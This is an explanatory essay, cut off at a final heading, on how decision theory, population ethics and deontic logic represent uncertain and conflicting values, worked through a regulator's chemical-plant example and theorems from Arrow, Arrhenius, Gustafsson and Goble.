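# How formal models represent uncertain and contradictory values

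## What is uncertainty about values, and how does it differ from uncertainty about facts?

Value uncertainty means being unsure how things rank in value, or how much better one is than another. It differs from uncertainty about facts because a person can know all the relevant facts and still have it. Philosophers, logicians and decision theorists have built several kinds of formal model that describe such a person without representing her as contradicting herself.

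A regulator has to decide what to do about an ageing chemical plant. She knows the chance of a leak, how many people live downwind, what the plant earns, whom it employs, and how each order she could give would affect all of these. Keeping the plant running would do the most good in total, but it would expose neighbours to a danger they never agreed to. She still cannot decide, because she does not know how much the neighbours' claim should count against the total good, and further inspection of the plant would not tell her.

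Governments face the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Moral Uncertainty*, a book on how to act when one is unsure what morality requires, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine a cabinet considering a carbon tax. The cabinet members know that the tax would make people now alive worse off and, by slowing climate change, make future people better off on balance. But they lack a way to weigh one group's interests against the other's.

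### Rankings and the numbers that stand for them

Most of decision theory assumes that uncertainty about values has already been resolved. In *Decision Theory*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (1994) explains to his students that choosing a standard of value belongs to moral philosophy, and that decision theory assumes somebody already has a standard and then expresses it precisely.

The simplest way to express it is a ranking, built from the relation "at least as good as". A is better than B if A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A. The two are equal in value if each is at least as good as the other. Theorists usually require the ranking to be complete, meaning that of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. They also usually require it to be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then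 A is at least as good as C.

Both completeness and transitivity can be questioned. Hansson says his own taste in music is incomplete, since he does not know whether he thinks the Goldberg Variations are better than Beethoven's Ninth, worse, or equally good. Such gaps often do no harm. A shopper who prefers soup A to both B and C does not need to compare B with C while A is available. Transitivity is harder to give up. Hansson's character Bob prefers Mozart to Haydn, Haydn to Beethoven, and Beethoven to Mozart. If he is offered one free record by any of the three, he would have been happier with another whichever he takes. But transitivity also has awkward cases. If a thousand cups of coffee each contain one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so each is as good as the next. Transitivity then implies that the first cup is exactly as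 good as the last, which anyone who dislikes sweet coffee will deny.

A utility function replaces the ranking with numbers, giving better options higher numbers. Any ranking based on numbers is complete and transitive, because the ordering of numbers is. So anyone who scores every option has assumed both conditions, whether or not she meant to.

Numbers earn their keep when the facts are uncertain. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and the expected utility of an option is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

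EU(A) = Σ P(O, if one chooses A) × U(O)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, can treat her patient's skin complaint with drug A, B or C. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. Of B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If the cure has a utility of 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, then B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has 90. Jill should therefore prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would be better.

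Jill is uncertain only about pharmacology. She started with the utilities 100, 90 and −100, which the regulator lacks. The regulator cannot get them from the theory's own account of utility either. That account rests on representation theorems, mathematical results showing that if the pattern of permissible choices meets certain structural conditions, those choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. The function summarises the pattern, which the regulator does not yet know.

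### The plant in numbers

Suppose the regulator has three options. She can let the plant run as it is (Run), order a costly refit that removes most of the danger (Retrofit), or shut it down (Close). A value system is a consistent set of value judgements that ranks the options, and she takes two of them seriously. Welfare ranks the options by total benefit, while Rights ranks them above all by whether people bear a danger they did not accept. Her credence is 0.6 that Welfare is the correct system and 0.4 that Rights is. All the numbers are invented.

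| Option | Welfare (credence 0.6) | Rights (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 100 | 0 |
| Retrofit | 80 | 60 |
| Close | 0 | 100 |

The scores measure choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing an option given all of a system's considerations. Which comparisons and calculations are valid depends on the type of scale, and MacAskill and colleagues list the types in order of how much information they carry.

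If the Welfare column is only ordinal, it gives the order Run, Retrofit, Close and nothing else. Any other numbers in the same order would do as well, for instance 3, 2, 1. On an interval scale the gaps have meaning too. One may multiply all the scores by the same positive number and add a constant, as in passing from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but make no other change:

new score = k × old score + c, with k > 0

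Doubling the Welfare scores and adding 10 gives 210, 170 and 10. The gap between Run and Retrofit grows from 20 to 40, and the gap between Retrofit and Close grows from 80 to 160, so the second gap is still four times the first. But the ratios between the scores themselves change, so we can't use the scores to say that one option is so many times as choiceworthy as another. That would require a ratio scale, where zero stands for none of the quantity being measured. The zeros in the table only mark the lowest score in each column.

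Comparing scores across columns, rather than within one, requires a common scale that fixes how many units of Rights equal one unit of Welfare. Moving from Run to Retrofit loses 20 on Welfare and gains 60 on Rights, so the gain looks three times as large as the loss. But dividing every Rights score by ten changes the column to 0, 6, 10, which contains the same information about Rights, and the gain shrinks to 6. The example stipulates a common scale, but whether real value systems have one has long been disputed.

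Retrofit is not the best option in either column, much as Jill's safe drug was certain not to be the best. Weighting the two value systems by our credence in each, as Jill does with the two drugs, is one of several rules for combining them, and it needs its own defence.

### Doubt about order, doubt about distance

*Value uncertainty and value instability in decision-making* (Hermerén, Brinck and colleagues, 2014) gives the most direct definition of the regulator's condition. A person is uncertain about her values at a time *t* if she has a set of values *a*, *b*, *c* and cannot decide at *t* on their ranking, the distances between them, or both.

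They think that people usually neglect doubt about the order of values, although it is very important. Most cultures recognise many of the same values, such as privacy or animal welfare, but differ over which comes first. Someone can also be sure of the order but unsure of the distances between options. She may know that she likes tea best, then coffee, then wine, but have no idea how the step from tea to coffee compares with the step from coffee to wine. Jill's case shows that these distances can decide what to do. If her order stays the same, with the cure best and death worst, but the value of partial relief drops from 90 to −90, drug A has an expected utility of −90 and she should gamble on B or C. Nobody would value partial relief from a rash that low, but the right number is far less obvious for a treatment that leaves the patient in constant pain.

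Hermerén and colleagues give an example similar to that of the chemical plant. In disputes about closing a nuclear power station, people appeal to trust, safety, efficiency, industrial competitiveness and cheap energy. These terms are all vague, so a person may be unsure which notion of safety she is supposed to rank before she can rank it. Hermerén and colleagues count this as a further type of value uncertainty, though it fits neither clause of their definition very well, since both presuppose that the items *a*, *b* and *c* are already clear.

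They separate all of this from value instability. A person's values are unstable if, between *t* and a later time, she changes her mind about the order or the distances. In what they call complex instability, she also finds it difficult at *t* to predict when and how her mind will change. Their hardest example is a three-year-old with a recurring neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, whose parents must choose whether to put her through another stem-cell transplantation. What the parents see as right may shift from day to day, or even hour to hour, while their information stays the same.

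Uncertainty and instability can occur in any combination. A regulator who is certain of Welfare in the spring and certain of Rights in the autumn is never uncertain, but her orders will still be inconsistent. A credence of 0.6 describes a single moment, so it doesn't capture such changes. Hermerén and colleagues single out regulators as needing to worry about instability, because they want their regulations to last.

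They also distinguish uncertainty about values from moral uncertainty, which they define as doubt about which ethical principle or framework to apply, such as utilitarianism, human rights or virtue ethics. Somebody who has never heard of any of these can still be unsure whether safety matters more than jobs. But a person who is unsure which theory is right will usually be unsure about values too, except where the rival theories recommend the same act. The authors concede that the distinction is less clear for particularists, philosophers who doubt that morality consists of general principles.

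MacAskill and colleagues do not make this distinction. They count their cabinet as morally uncertain even though its members may never have compared two theories, and the "theories" in their framework can be single considerations, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. The two usages are easy to reconcile if value uncertainty is the wider term. It then covers every doubt about how things rank or how far apart they are, and moral uncertainty is the part that concerns which moral theory or principle is correct. The regulator has both kinds of uncertainty because she has credences in Welfare and Rights.

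Hermerén and colleagues do not treat value uncertainty as simply a defect to remove. They point out that the parties to the nuclear dispute might have made serious mistakes, and later regretted them, if all had been certain. They add that treating all the parties as certain may give a false picture of where they stand.

### Whether it is doubt about facts in disguise

A sceptic may reply that uncertainty about values is nothing special, because all uncertainty is about facts and probability is the tool for representing it. Richard Bradley and Mareile Drechsler of the London School of Economics use the name "default view" for a similar claim, that a single probability function can capture all uncertainty. They test it on the decision theory of the statistician Leonard Savage in *Types of Uncertainty* (2013).

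Savage drew a decision as a table with acts as rows, possible states of the world as columns, and a consequence in every cell. His example is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer or throw it away, and the only thing she does not know is the state of the egg. Bradley and Drechsler call this state uncertainty and have no quarrel with using probabilities for it, at least when the cook has enough information to settle on one. But doubt can enter the table in three other places. Applied to the plant, their four types look like this:

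| Type | What the person does not know | At the plant |
|---|---|---|
| State uncertainty | which state of the world is the actual one | whether a corroded valve will fail this year |
| Option uncertainty | what an act would lead to in a given state | whether the refit would hold if the valve did fail |
| State-space uncertainty | what the possible states are | whether the plant can fail in a way that no engineer has listed |
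| Ethical uncertainty | what value to put on the consequences | how much an unaccepted danger counts against prosperity |

"Ethical" here covers anything that matters to the person deciding, not only morality, so "ethical uncertainty" means much the same as "value uncertainty". They also grade every type of uncertainty by severity. Uncertainty is mild when a person can make a precise judgement and severe when they can make only a partial or imprecise one, and ignorance is the level beyond severe.

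Ethical uncertainty is hard to reduce to factual uncertainty. One attempt holds that a thing has value for a person only because, and only as far as, she prefers it. On this view, if she is unsure how much she wants to win a Porsche, that is because she does not know how fast or how safe it is. Bradley and Drechsler respond with a buyer who knows every specification of the latest Porsche and the latest Ferrari and is still unsure whether speed matters more than safety. Plausibly, this buyer is unsure about a fact about her own tastes, which a few test drives might settle. That explanation works badly for someone choosing between the violin and fencing, because her tastes will depend on which she takes up. It also works badly for someone who wonders whether to help a friend or further her own interests, because she wants to know what she should prefer, and even a perfect report of what she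 does prefer would not tell her.

The more serious attempt is cognitivism, which treats value judgements as beliefs about objective normative facts. The regulator is then unsure whether it is *true* that the neighbours' claim outweighs the total benefit, and she can have a credence in that as in anything else. In 1988 the philosopher David Lewis showed that a crude version, which equates an act's desirability with the probability that it is good, conflicts with the rest of decision theory. Bradley and Drechsler adapt his argument to Savage's table.

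Let every consequence be either good (utility 1) or bad (utility 0), and let G be the set of states in which act A turns out well. The expected utility of A is then the probability of G. In Savage's framework the probabilities of states do not depend on what one does, so becoming sure that one will do A must not change the probability of G, whatever else one believes. Now suppose that one learns Q: either A would not turn out well, or one will not do A. If one is sure one will do A, Q rules out G, so G has probability 0. If one is not sure, G can still have a probability above 0, even though the framework requires the two probabilities to be equal.

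Lewis concluded from his argument that no belief fully determines a desire. Bradley and Drechsler draw a much weaker conclusion. They note that the result could be due to the assumption that states are independent of acts, and that in any case the argument does not depend on facts about goodness being independent of what the person desires. The argument therefore does not support or undermine cognitivism.

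Bradley and Drechsler see a drawback in cognitivism. The cognitivist must put claims about value into the same probability function as empirical claims, and claims about value are much harder to settle. They think we are normally so uncertain about value claims that no precise credence is available. The alternative is to accept that a person can know all the facts and still be unsure how desirable something is. That doubt then needs its own measuring tools, and for severe cases they suggest using a set of utility functions instead of a single one. They do not choose between the two positions. In their abstract, they claim that one cannot reduce the other forms of uncertainty to empirical uncertainty about the state of the world without increasing its severity. This is weaker than claiming that no reduction is possible.

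The thesis is a persuasive description of what usually happens, but it is not a theorem. Bradley and Drechsler write that "in a very rough sense, total uncertainty is conserved", but they offer no way to measure the total. The thesis does show that the plant example is an easy case, because a regulator with credences of exactly 0.6 and 0.4 faces only mild uncertainty in their sense. If they are right about our normal condition, few real regulators face uncertainty that mild.

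Some years earlier, Hansson (1996), in *Decision-Making Under Great Uncertainty*, gave a different list of four types of uncertainty for decisions too uncertain for traditional decision theory to handle, illustrating it with environmental issues. The four are uncertainty of demarcation, where it is unclear what the options are; uncertainty of consequences; uncertainty of reliance, where one cannot tell whether to trust what others, such as experts, report; and uncertainty of values, where the values relevant to the decision are not precise enough. Bradley and Drechsler's scheme has no separate category for reliance, though a regulator who gets her leak figures from the plant's owner faces this kind of uncertainty. Both lists separate uncertainty about values from uncertainty about consequences.

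In *Introducing the Argumentative Turn in Policy Analysis*, Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn (2016) write that richer versions of probability, such as intervals or probabilities of probabilities, "obviously cannot capture" uncertainty about values or about demarcation. They make this claim in a note, without proof, and it concerns methods for representing doubt about facts. They prefer to analyse the arguments for and against a policy. Assigning credences to whole value systems is a different proposal and has to be judged separately.

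### Unsure, torn, or with nothing to be unsure of

A regulator who says she does not know what matters more may be in any of three conditions that look the same to an observer.

A person may think that one ranking is right but not know which. *What ought to be our response to moral uncertainty* (2023), a post on the London School of Economics philosophy blog, likens this to a scientist's uncertainty about which model to use. In its example, a person is uncertain which of two moral views is correct. Options A and B are both permissible under one view, but only B is permissible under the other. Credences suit this person well because they measure how likely she thinks each view is to be correct, and a good argument could change them.

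A person may also be torn between things she values. Hermerén and colleagues describe Swedish social democrats who want to serve the party, serve the unions and get ahead in politics themselves. They present this as a case of value uncertainty or of instability, depending on how one reads it, but such a politician may be certain that he wants all three things and be unable to have them all. Telling him that there is a 60 per cent chance he "really" cares about the unions would misunderstand him. A number could still be useful as a weight that measures how much the unions matter to him, rather than as a credence.

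Finally, there may be no fact about which option is better. Hermerén and colleagues ask whether one can compare a cup of coffee with a stem-cell transplant. Parents whose child needs the transplant find the choice simple, while others may find the comparison itself alien. Hermerén and colleagues suspect that this reaction has a more fundamental cause than lack of experience. If they are right, a person who keeps reflecting to discover the ranking is looking for something that does not exist, though she might still create one by deciding.

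Their definition does not distinguish these three conditions, because "cannot decide" applies to all of them. In one passage they describe value uncertainty as a kind that "cannot be settled", but elsewhere they recommend more research and more time for reflection, which would be odd advice if nothing could settle it. It helps a little to imagine that the regulator has an adviser who knows every truth about value. If she was unsure, the adviser can resolve her uncertainty by naming the correct ranking. If there was no fact about which ranking is correct, the adviser has nothing to report. If she was torn, the adviser can tell her that both values matter, which she already knew. The adviser might also be able to tell her exactly how much each one matters, but then she was unsure as well as torn, as real people probably often are.

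In the plant example, we assume the regulator is unsure, meaning she believes that either Welfare or Rights is correct, and her confidence in Welfare is 0.6. If she were torn instead, 0.6 could only be the weight she gives to total benefit, and we would have no reason to expect it to move towards 0 or 1 as she learned more moral philosophy.

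## What goes wrong when one ranking must satisfy contradictory judgements?

People's actual judgements are often inconsistent, unlike the regulator's two value systems, which conflict with each other but are each consistent. Someone can accept several plausible value judgements that no single ranking can satisfy together, and then no utility function can fit them all.

What the regulator can do about a contradiction depends on its source. If she lets one plant run in the spring and closes an identical plant in the autumn, she can remove the contradiction by deciding which order she still endorses. But she may also hold two principles, that her orders should do the most good and that nobody should bear a danger they did not accept. If every possible order for some plant breaks one of them, revising a single order will not help. A principle can also clash with a verdict on one case. For example,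 she may believe in doing the most good but object when she sees which village that would put at risk. Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, a thesis on how to value populations, notes that people ordinarily test moral views this way, against their firm beliefs about particular cases, most of them hypothetical. Such a clash shows that either the view or the belief is wrong, but not which one.

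Contradictions also arise between people. Suppose a board of three must decide about the plant. One member ranks the options Run, Retrofit, Close, from best to worst. Another ranks them Retrofit, Close, Run, and the third ranks them Close, Run, Retrofit. Two of the three then prefer Run to Retrofit, two prefer Retrofit to Close, and two prefer Close to Run. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each member's ranking is consistent.

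The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, points out that Arrow's theorem depends on constraints that may not apply to AI systems, such as having no way to compare one person's preferences with another's. The standard remedy for Arrow's problem is to allow comparisons of welfare between people. But Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, shows that such comparisons lead to a different kind of impossibility theorem, which can apply even to one person's judgements.

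### Cycles and the money pump

The board's cycle can occur within one head. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who could have any of three contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500, or assistant professor at $6,000. She prefers full to associate, because it carries more prestige for only slightly less money, and she prefers associate to assistant for the same reason. But she prefers assistant to full, because it pays a lot more. None of the three judgements is silly. A utility function U that fitted them would need

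U(full) > U(associate) > U(assistant) > U(full)

which makes U(full) greater than itself. Changing the scale can't help, since the trouble is already there in the order.

Her dean can profit from her cyclic preferences. She starts with the full professorship, and he charges her $20 to swap it for the assistant post. She pays another $20 to swap that for the associate post, and a third $20 to get the full professorship back. She has paid $60 to end up where she began, and the dean can repeat the trades. Philosophers call her a money pump, and many infer that cyclic preferences are irrational.

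The main reply is that she should look ahead. If she knows all the offers in advance, she can reason backwards from the last one. She would pay to swap the associate contract back for the full one, so accepting the associate contract would leave her with the full one and less money. She prefers the assistant post to that, so she stops after the first swap. She has not been exploited, because she paid $20 for a contract she prefers to her original one.

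Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this version, but he has another in which the payment comes first. In the contracts example, the dean offers to let her keep the full professorship for $20 and end the matter there. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post in exchange, and if she refuses that too, the assistant post. Reasoning backwards again, she sees that she would accept the final offer, so refusing the associate post would get her the assistant post. She would therefore accept the associate post, so refusing to pay would leave her with it. She would rather have the full professorship and $20 less than the associate post, so her foresight leads her to pay for something she could have kept for nothing.

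The argument assumes that the rational choice at each step depends only on what she can still get. Someone who makes a plan and sticks to it would reject that assumption, but Gustafsson also argues against this response. He wants to show that the preferences are irrational, not that they are expensive, so he does not claim that anyone is likely to meet such a dean. A more ordinary problem arises when a regulator with cyclic preferences has all three options open at once. She ranks each of them below another, like Hansson's Bob choosing a free record, so her preferences don't determine a choice.

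### A cycle made of principles

The academic could break her cycle by deciding how many dollars a step in rank is worth to her. Some cycles, unlike hers, arise even when people compare options carefully. The best-known evidence for this comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare possible populations that differ in how many people live and how well their lives go. Eckersley is interested in it because systems that allocate medical care, assess offenders' risk for courts or control weapons have to trade off people's lives and welfare.

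He presents two of Arrhenius's impossibility theorems. The simpler one has four conditions, all of which apply only when other things are equal. A life has positive welfare if it is worth living for the person who lives it.

- Quality: there is some population of equally and very well-off people that is at least as good as any population, of whatever size, in which all lives are barely worth living.
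- Inequality Aversion: take a group of well-off people and any two lower levels of welfare. If enough other people live at the bottom level, it would be at least as good for everybody to live at the middle one.
- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, it is the better population.
- Dominance Addition: making everyone in a population better off, and adding more people whose lives are worth living, does not make things worse.

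The populations below show how these conditions conflict. A welfare level of 0 means a neutral life, 1 to 3 a life barely worth living, and 100 an excellent life. The numbers are invented, because the proof in Arrhenius's thesis requires only that groups of a suitable size exist.

| Population | Who lives in it | What the conditions imply |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 1 million people at 100 | at least as good as Crowd (Quality) |
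| Mixed | 1 million people at 101 and 200 million at 1 | not worse than Few (Dominance Addition) |
| Level | 201 million people at 2 | at least as good as Mixed (Inequality Aversion) |
| Crowd | 201 million people at 3 | better than Level (Egalitarian Dominance) |

Crowd is better than Level, and Level is at least as good as Mixed, so by transitivity Crowd is better than Mixed. Few is at least as good as Crowd, so Few is also better than Mixed. This contradicts Dominance Addition, which implies that Mixed is not worse than Few.

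Most readers will probably want to resist the step from Mixed to Level, because a million people fall from splendid lives to barely tolerable ones so that 200 million others can gain a little. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* (Thomas, 2016) explains why the step is plausible. If one can get from 101 down to 2 in a finite number of small steps, it is hard to see how the loss could matter infinitely more than the gain, so enough gains should outweigh it. Someone who thinks excellent lives are in a category of their own can deny this and reject Inequality Aversion.

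The proof does not assume that the ranking is complete, so saying that some populations can't be compared does not by itself avoid the proof's conclusion. The incomparable pairs would have to include some that the four conditions rank.

Familiar ways of scoring populations each break one condition. Total utilitarians treat the levels as amounts and add them up, which gives Crowd 603 million and Few 100 million. A crowd can always be made large enough to score higher, so this rule breaks Quality. Taking the average breaks Dominance Addition, because the average falls from 100 in Few to about 1.5 in Mixed. Arrhenius also describes a rule that looks only at the best-off people, which breaks Inequality Aversion, and a rule that counts all populations as equally good, which breaks Egalitarian Dominance. Each of these four rules satisfies the other three conditions. Any three conditions are therefore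 consistent, and someone who checked them two or three at a time would never find the contradiction.

Eckersley traces theorems like this to a conflict between the aims of raising total welfare, raising average welfare and avoiding suffering. He expects similar results for freedom, knowledge and other goods, and suggests that welfare has more of them only because scholars have been modelling it mathematically for over a century. This is a conjecture, but it has some support from impossibility results that researchers had already proved about fairness.

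### Trying to get out

One obvious way to handle competing aims is to set an exchange rate between them. Suppose we score a population by its total welfare plus a million times its average. For Few, the total and the average then contribute 100 million each. For Crowd, the total contributes 603 million and the average only 3 million, so Crowd scores far higher and the average barely affects the result. Eckersley similarly warns that a rate that looks sensible for today's population could make the average almost irrelevant if technology allowed a much larger one. He also considers curved formulas and a "parliament" in which moral theories vote, and thinks they all have a version of this problem. Any formula that produces a complete and transitive ranking must break one of the four conditions. Choosing a rate determines which one, usually without anyone having argued for that choice.

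Engineers can't avoid the choice by having a machine learn the ranking from people's decisions, because the contradiction is in those decisions too. Supervisors who compare Few with Mixed, Mixed with Level, and so on, may well give exactly the answers that form the cycle. Eckersley objects that if the machine's output is still a utility function or a complete ranking, the problem will persist at every stage of training. The machine will have to get at least one of the supervisors' judgements wrong, and which one may depend on accidents in the training data.

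Another reply is that today's systems make only small changes to the world and never choose between populations of 200 million. Eckersley answers that the same tensions already arise in bureaucracies and decision-support tools, where a chain of small decisions can add up to something nobody would accept, but he gives no worked example of this. Arrhenius, more cautiously, says that showing the paradox to be a practical problem would take much work in economics, history, environmental science and other fields, and he does not attempt it. He is interested in what the paradox implies for moral theory.

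The remaining option, and the one philosophers propose most often, is to drop a condition, usually Quality. Dropping Quality roughly means accepting what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

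There is a good case for giving up Quality. The other conditions are hard to deny, especially Egalitarian Dominance, while Quality requires a judgement about populations too large to imagine. Giving it up also leaves total utilitarianism available, which is simple and consistent. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and demographers agreed that an adequate approach to population ethics need not avoid the conclusion. One of them, Dean Spears, reports in *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for population ethics* (2021) that they had different reasons. Some think the conclusion is true, some are unsure but think it would not matter much, and others think it makes no sense. Readers of his post complained that a joint statement relies on the signatories' reputations instead of offering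 new arguments, and others replied that the field had been ignoring the old arguments for decades. The statement is weak evidence that the conclusion is true, but better evidence that not every competent judge accepts Quality.

But accepting the Repugnant Conclusion has worse implications than it first appears to. Thomas also reconstructs a theorem of Arrhenius's that leads to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, on which enough lives barely worth living can outweigh the loss of the excellent lives and the addition of any number of terrible ones. The theorem keeps Egalitarian Dominance and Dominance Addition and adds two conditions on how one person's losses weigh against other people's gains. Arrhenius later based a further theorem, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), on a condition only slightly stronger than avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A total utilitarian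 can consistently accept both conclusions, but fewer people will want to accept the second.

Eckersley rejects this option for a different reason. He thinks it would be irresponsible at present to build one of the unwelcome conclusions into a system, because people are so uncertain about the conditions and there is so little political consensus. He objects to imposing a conclusion without arguing that it is false, so someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion could agree with him. He would rather give up the demand for one certain ranking, and either leave some comparisons open or assign probabilities to rival rankings.

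One could also keep all four conditions and give up transitivity, so that the judgements about Few, Mixed, Level and Crowd no longer contradict one another. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, doubts that this helps anyone who has to act. If an act is right only when its outcome is at least as good as every alternative, then in a cycle every act is wrong. He also shows that the same problem returns when he restates conditions much like these as rules about choice. Suppose all four populations are available. It is wrong to choose Level, because everyone could be better off in Crowd. If Level is wrong, so is Mixed, which is less equal and has a lower average. If Mixed is wrong, so is Few, because Mixed has a million people who are better off than anyone in Few, and its other inhabitants also have lives worth living. If Few is wrong, so is Crowd, by the corresponding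 version of Quality.

This argument does not assume that "better than" is transitive. Arrhenius gets a contradiction by adding the premise that in any situation at least one available act is not wrong. Someone can deny this premise and hold that real moral dilemmas exist, but she then has to explain how a person can be obliged to do each of two incompatible things without the obligations being contradictory.

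## Can conflicting obligations be stated without contradiction?

The town's waterworks needs chlorine from the regulator's plant, so the plant ought to run. But the plant's neighbours never accepted the danger, so it ought not to run. A regulator who believes both has not obviously contradicted herself, because two groups can have incompatible claims on the plant at the same time, even though it cannot both run and not run.

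Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, writes "it ought to be that A" as OA. If A stands for "the plant runs", the regulator accepts OA and O(not-A). She would contradict herself only if she also accepted not-OA, which denies that the plant ought to run. The conflict is therefore easy to state without contradiction, but it is harder to find rules of reasoning that don't derive a contradiction, or a worse result, from it.

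### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

Two rules about O cause most of the trouble. Aggregation lets one infer O(A and B) from OA and OB. Inheritance lets one infer OB from OA whenever A entails B. Nair, in *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations*, illustrates inheritance with a speed limit: if drivers ought to drive at less than fifty miles per hour, they ought to drive at less than a hundred. Both rules look harmless, but a single conflict is enough to produce this derivation:

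1. OA: the plant ought to run.
2. O(not-A): the plant ought not to run.
3. O(A and not-A), from lines 1 and 2 by aggregation.
4. "A and not-A" entails B, whatever B is, because in classical logic a contradiction entails everything.
5. OB, from lines 3 and 4 by inheritance.

B could be any statement, such as "the regulator floods the village", so everything becomes obligatory. Logicians call this deontic explosion. The regulator can then no longer distinguish what she ought to do from what she need not do.

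Standard deontic logic never gets as far as line 3, because it contains an axiom, known as D, on which lines 1 and 2 already contradict each other:

if OA, then not-O(not-A)

In the usual model for this logic, some possible worlds are ideal, and OA is true when A holds in every ideal world. Axiom D amounts to assuming that at least one ideal world exists. If OA and O(not-A) were both true, the plant would have to both run and not run in that world.

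Deleting D does not help. If there are no ideal worlds, every statement trivially holds in all of them, so everything is obligatory. Lou Goble makes this objection to a 1962 proposal in his survey of conflicts for the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (ed. Gabbay, Horty et al., 2013). But keeping D also causes a problem, because conflicts seem to be common. Goble's example is Ada, who promised to take her son to the circus on the afternoon when her committee meets. Going to the circus means missing the meeting, so by inheritance she ought to miss it, but she also ought to attend. Standard deontic logic, which includes D, therefore treats this ordinary scheduling conflict as impossible.

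### What each repair gives up

To allow conflicts, one has to drop D and also weaken aggregation, inheritance, or the classical rule about contradictions. An example popularized by the philosopher John Horty tests whether the weakened logic is still strong enough. Smith's country requires him to fight in the army (F) or perform alternative service (S), and his religion requires him not to fight. It seems to follow that he ought to perform alternative service. In symbols, O(F or S) and O(not-F) should give OS. Smith's two obligations do not conflict, so a logic revised to allow conflicts should still support this inference.

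Paraconsistent logics reject line 4, so a contradiction no longer entails everything. The regulator can keep aggregation and inheritance, and even accept O(A and not-A), without having to flood the village. The drawback is that these logics must also block a short proof that contradictions entail everything: A entails "A or B", and "A or B" together with not-A entails B. Most paraconsistent logicians reject the last step, but Smith needs that step to get from "fight or serve" and "not fight" to "serve". His inference then fails without a further assumption, for instance that no contradiction arises about fighting.

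Some paraconsistent systems also block explosion in only some cases. *Swap Kripke models for deontic LFIs* (2025) describes one with both a weak "not", for which contradictions are harmless, and a strong "not" that behaves classically. The logic can represent conflicts if "forbidden" means "obligatory not to" in the weak sense, but explosion returns if the strong sense is used. The system therefore cannot handle the dilemma of Sophie, the mother in William Styron's novel who must choose which of her two children will be killed. *Modal Extensions of CLoN with Bi-neighborhood Semantics* (2026) connects another paraconsistent logic with dialetheism, the bolder view that some contradictions are true, moral dilemmas among them. Saying only that the regulator is in a difficult position does not require dialetheism.

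Giving up aggregation is less drastic because it leaves classical logic unchanged. The model then has several sets of ideal worlds rather than one, perhaps one set for each source of obligation, and OA is true if A holds in all the ideal worlds of at least one source. The plant runs in every world that is ideal for the waterworks and in none that is ideal for the neighbours. No source requires it both to run and not to run, so line 3 does not follow.

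But this logic is too weak to show that Smith ought to serve. He fights in some of the worlds that are ideal by the law, and he neither fights nor serves in some of the worlds that are ideal by his religion, so neither source by itself demands service. One can reply that Smith does not need this conclusion, because he will serve anyway if he does what each source demands. Goble reports Horty's answer that we also want to know what else is true of Smith. For example, if anyone who ought to serve ought to enrol in a training programme, we cannot conclude that Smith ought to enrol until we have established that he ought to serve.

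One compromise is to aggregate two obligations only when they can be fulfilled together. This gives the right answer for Smith, but it doesn't prevent explosion. Inheritance gives O(A or B) from OA, and O(not-A or B) from O(not-A). If B is possible, these two new obligations can be fulfilled together, so they can be aggregated. Together they entail B, so the conflict over A makes everything possible obligatory.

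Goble's own proposal restricted inheritance instead. One may infer OB from OA only if A is also permitted, that is, if there is no obligation to bring about not-A. The regulator then can't infer anything from O(A and not-A), because she is obliged to avoid contradictions. Smith's inference is valid once we add the premise that he is permitted to serve without fighting.

Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012), in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, object that users have to add such permissions by hand. In a complicated set of rules, finding out which permissions are safe may take a lot of reasoning, and the logic doesn't help with that. If a user declares A permitted when O(not-A) is derivable, she introduces a contradiction, and every statement then follows.

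The restriction can also block too many inferences. In one of Goble's examples, Roberts ought to pay federal taxes and register for national service, but he also ought not to pay those taxes and ought to volunteer with the homeless. The conflict is only about taxes, so it seems he ought to register and ought to volunteer, but restricted inheritance lets us infer at most one of these. Goble later wrote that he had become less optimistic about these logics, which have "a strong air of the ad hoc".

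There are other reasons to doubt inheritance. In the same handbook, Hilpinen and McNamara trace one to Stephen Langton (1150–1228), whose example was about willing but also works for obligation. A man can visit his sick father only if his father is sick, so if he ought to visit his sick father, inheritance implies that his father ought to be sick. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, discusses a more recent case in which a man is invited to his former girlfriend's wedding. It would be best if he accepted and behaved himself, but he would in fact misbehave if he went. Some philosophers hold that he ought not to accept, even if he ought to accept and behave.

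### Why the conclusions have to be provisional

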